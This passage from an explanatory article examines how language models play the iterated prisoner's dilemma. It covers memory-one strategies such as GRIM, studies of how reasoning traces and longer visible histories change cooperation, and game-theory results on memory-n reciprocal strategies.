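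GRIM behaves this way with only one round of memory, although the behaviour looks like long memory. To distinguish GRIM from a player who remembers earlier rounds, you need a round of mutual cooperation after a defection. GRIM would then continue to cooperate, and a player with a lasting grudge would not. The two-round experiment includes this case. GPT-4o, whose one-round answers are exactly GRIM, cooperated in 43 of 50 calls. Claude, which had looked like Forgiver, cooperated in none, as a player with a lasting grudge would.

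*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* gives some evidence of how earlier rounds affect a move. In the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning, played 250 games, 50 against each of five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and GRIM. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers used two multiple-choice questions to measure how it classified its opponent and which move it favoured.

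In one game against a player who always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. That game alone doesn't rule out one round of memory, because a player with a pCC of 6/7 and a pDC of 0 could easily produce it. The model's reasoning is better evidence that it used more than one round. In round 14 of another game against the same kind of opponent, it reviewed the visible rounds, concluded that the opponent had always cooperated, and settled on defection within about five sentences.

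Across the 250 games, changes in the model's belief about the opponent predicted later changes in its choice of move better than changes in its choice predicted later changes in its belief. This held for all five opponents. In the median case, the belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against a constant defector and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The choice did not settle until about 98% of the way through.

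The model often misidentified tit-for-tat opponents. As mutual defections accumulated in the visible history, it increasingly treated the opponent as a constant defector and kept defecting, although cooperating would have led the opponent to cooperate again. It might have tried cooperating after a single DD round. For a player like this, pDD depends on how long the deadlock has lasted, so a value measured in one game may not apply to another.

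### Showing the model more of the past

In *The Memory Curse*, seven open-weight models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The prompt showed the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting three times at a temperature of 0.7. The paper reports that cooperation declined with longer recall in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

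The prisoner's dilemma is mostly an exception. Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round once they could see at least one earlier round, and more history made no difference. The other two were GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B:

| Rounds shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 99% | 92% | 85% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 12% | 21% |
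| Mistral-7B | 82% | 100% | 97% | 97% | 94% | 96% | 94% | 91% | 85% |

A memory-one player would ignore the extra rounds, so all the columns from 1 onwards should be about the same, but for GPT-OSS-20B they clearly differ. Its strategy as measured with one-round prompts predicts nearly full cooperation in a game with ten visible rounds, but the actual cooperation rate is less than a quarter.

Since no player defected in the five steady models' games, the results show only that long runs of mutual cooperation didn't lead these models to defect. The same models might react to a defection very differently when given 80 rounds of history than when given one.

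Prompt length alone could also change behaviour. To check this, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt of another game, the Trust Game, but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, but less when they kept more of the real rounds, so the content of the earlier rounds mattered. The two real rounds also change as the players become more cooperative, so this isn't quite the test from the start of the section.

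Written reasoning usually made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 6.9% when it reasoned first. Pal and colleagues' models had to answer with a single letter, although GPT-5 could still use hidden reasoning. Their two-round answers may therefore understate how much earlier rounds affect a model that writes out its reasoning first.

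### What players can gain from a longer memory

In theory, a longer memory helps a player forgive without being exploited. Glynatsi and colleagues studied reactive strategies that depend on the other player's last n moves, in endless donation games with benefit b and cost c. They worked out which of these strategies are partners.

The rule is simplest for players who only count how many of those n moves were defections. Such a player must always cooperate after n cooperative moves. After k defections, they can cooperate with a probability of at most

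1 − (k/n)(c/b)

If the benefit is three times the cost, the limits are:

| Rounds remembered | After one defection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | | |
| 2 | 83% | 67% | |
| 3 | 89% | 78% | 67% |

The 83% comes from considering an opponent who defects every second round. A player who remembers two rounds always sees one defection and cooperates with some probability p. Over two rounds, the opponent receives 2pb on average and loses c once, while full cooperation would give 2(b − c). Alternating is no better than full cooperation if 2pb − c ≤ 2(b − c), which gives p ≤ 1 − c/(2b). Tit-for-two-tats always cooperates after a single defection, so its p is 1, which exceeds this limit, and the alternating opponent can exploit it.

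To prove that these limits are sufficient, Glynatsi and colleagues extended Press and Dyson's argument about memory. Against a player who looks only at your last n moves, you always have a deterministic best reply that depends only on those same moves. For n = 2, that leaves 16 replies to check. The task is much bigger for strategies that also use the player's own moves, as the models' do. Pal and colleagues' method compares a two-round strategy with all 2²¹ (about two million) deterministic ones.

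Longer memory can also make punishment last longer. In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (2017), Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues study a strategy called all-or-none. With two rounds of memory, it cooperates only if both players made the same move in each of those rounds. A player who defects against it gets b in that round and nothing in the next two, compared with 3(b − c) for cooperating, so defecting doesn't pay as long as c is at most two thirds of b. For win-stay lose-shift, which is all-or-none with one round of memory, the limit is half of b. But two players using the two-round version recover more slowly from a mistake, losing three rounds of mutual cooperation instead of two.

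Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players who copied successful strategies, with up to three rounds of memory. Cooperation generally increased with memory, and increased more when players could respond to the order of past moves than when they could only count them. The evolved strategies punished a defection in the last round more than one from two rounds ago, although the partner conditions are the same for both. This is because random mutation never produces a player whose probability of cooperating after full cooperation is exactly 1. Among players with a probability of, say, 0.99, those who punish without delay last longer.

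These results don't contradict *The Memory Curse*. In the simulations, a longer memory makes more strategies possible, and selection removes the ones that do badly. No comparable process occurs when a researcher adds 78 rounds to a language model's prompt.

### Sixteen probabilities or four

The number of calls needed per model rises quickly with the length of memory, from 250 for one round to 1,050 for two, and three rounds would take 4,250 calls, covering 85 questions. Estimating the 16 probabilities for two rounds from recorded games is harder still, because a player who seldom reaches DD will hardly ever reach it twice in a row.

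The extra 800 calls changed almost nothing for GPT-4o. For the other four models, they changed the prediction against a constant defector, and for Gemini and Llama they also changed whether the strategy counted as a partner. A researcher who expects the model to meet only cooperative players could still omit the extra calls.

A model may also use only part of the earlier round. All 16 of Claude's answers depend only on the last outcome and on whether the other agent exploited Claude in the round before. Seven probabilities therefore reproduce them exactly, one after CD and two each after CC, DC and DD. This lowers the BIC penalty from 80 to 20 with no loss of fit. Llama's answers also need only seven probabilities, but they are grouped differently. After CD, its response depends on whether the earlier round was CC, CD or one in which Llama defected. After DC, it depends on whether Llama had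 also exploited the other agent in the round before.

Choosing the groups after seeing the answers makes the fit look better than it is, so the researcher should test the groups on new calls, preferably with different wording. Some of the new calls should use three-round histories, because the two-round data don't show whether the models' answers also depend on what happened three rounds ago.
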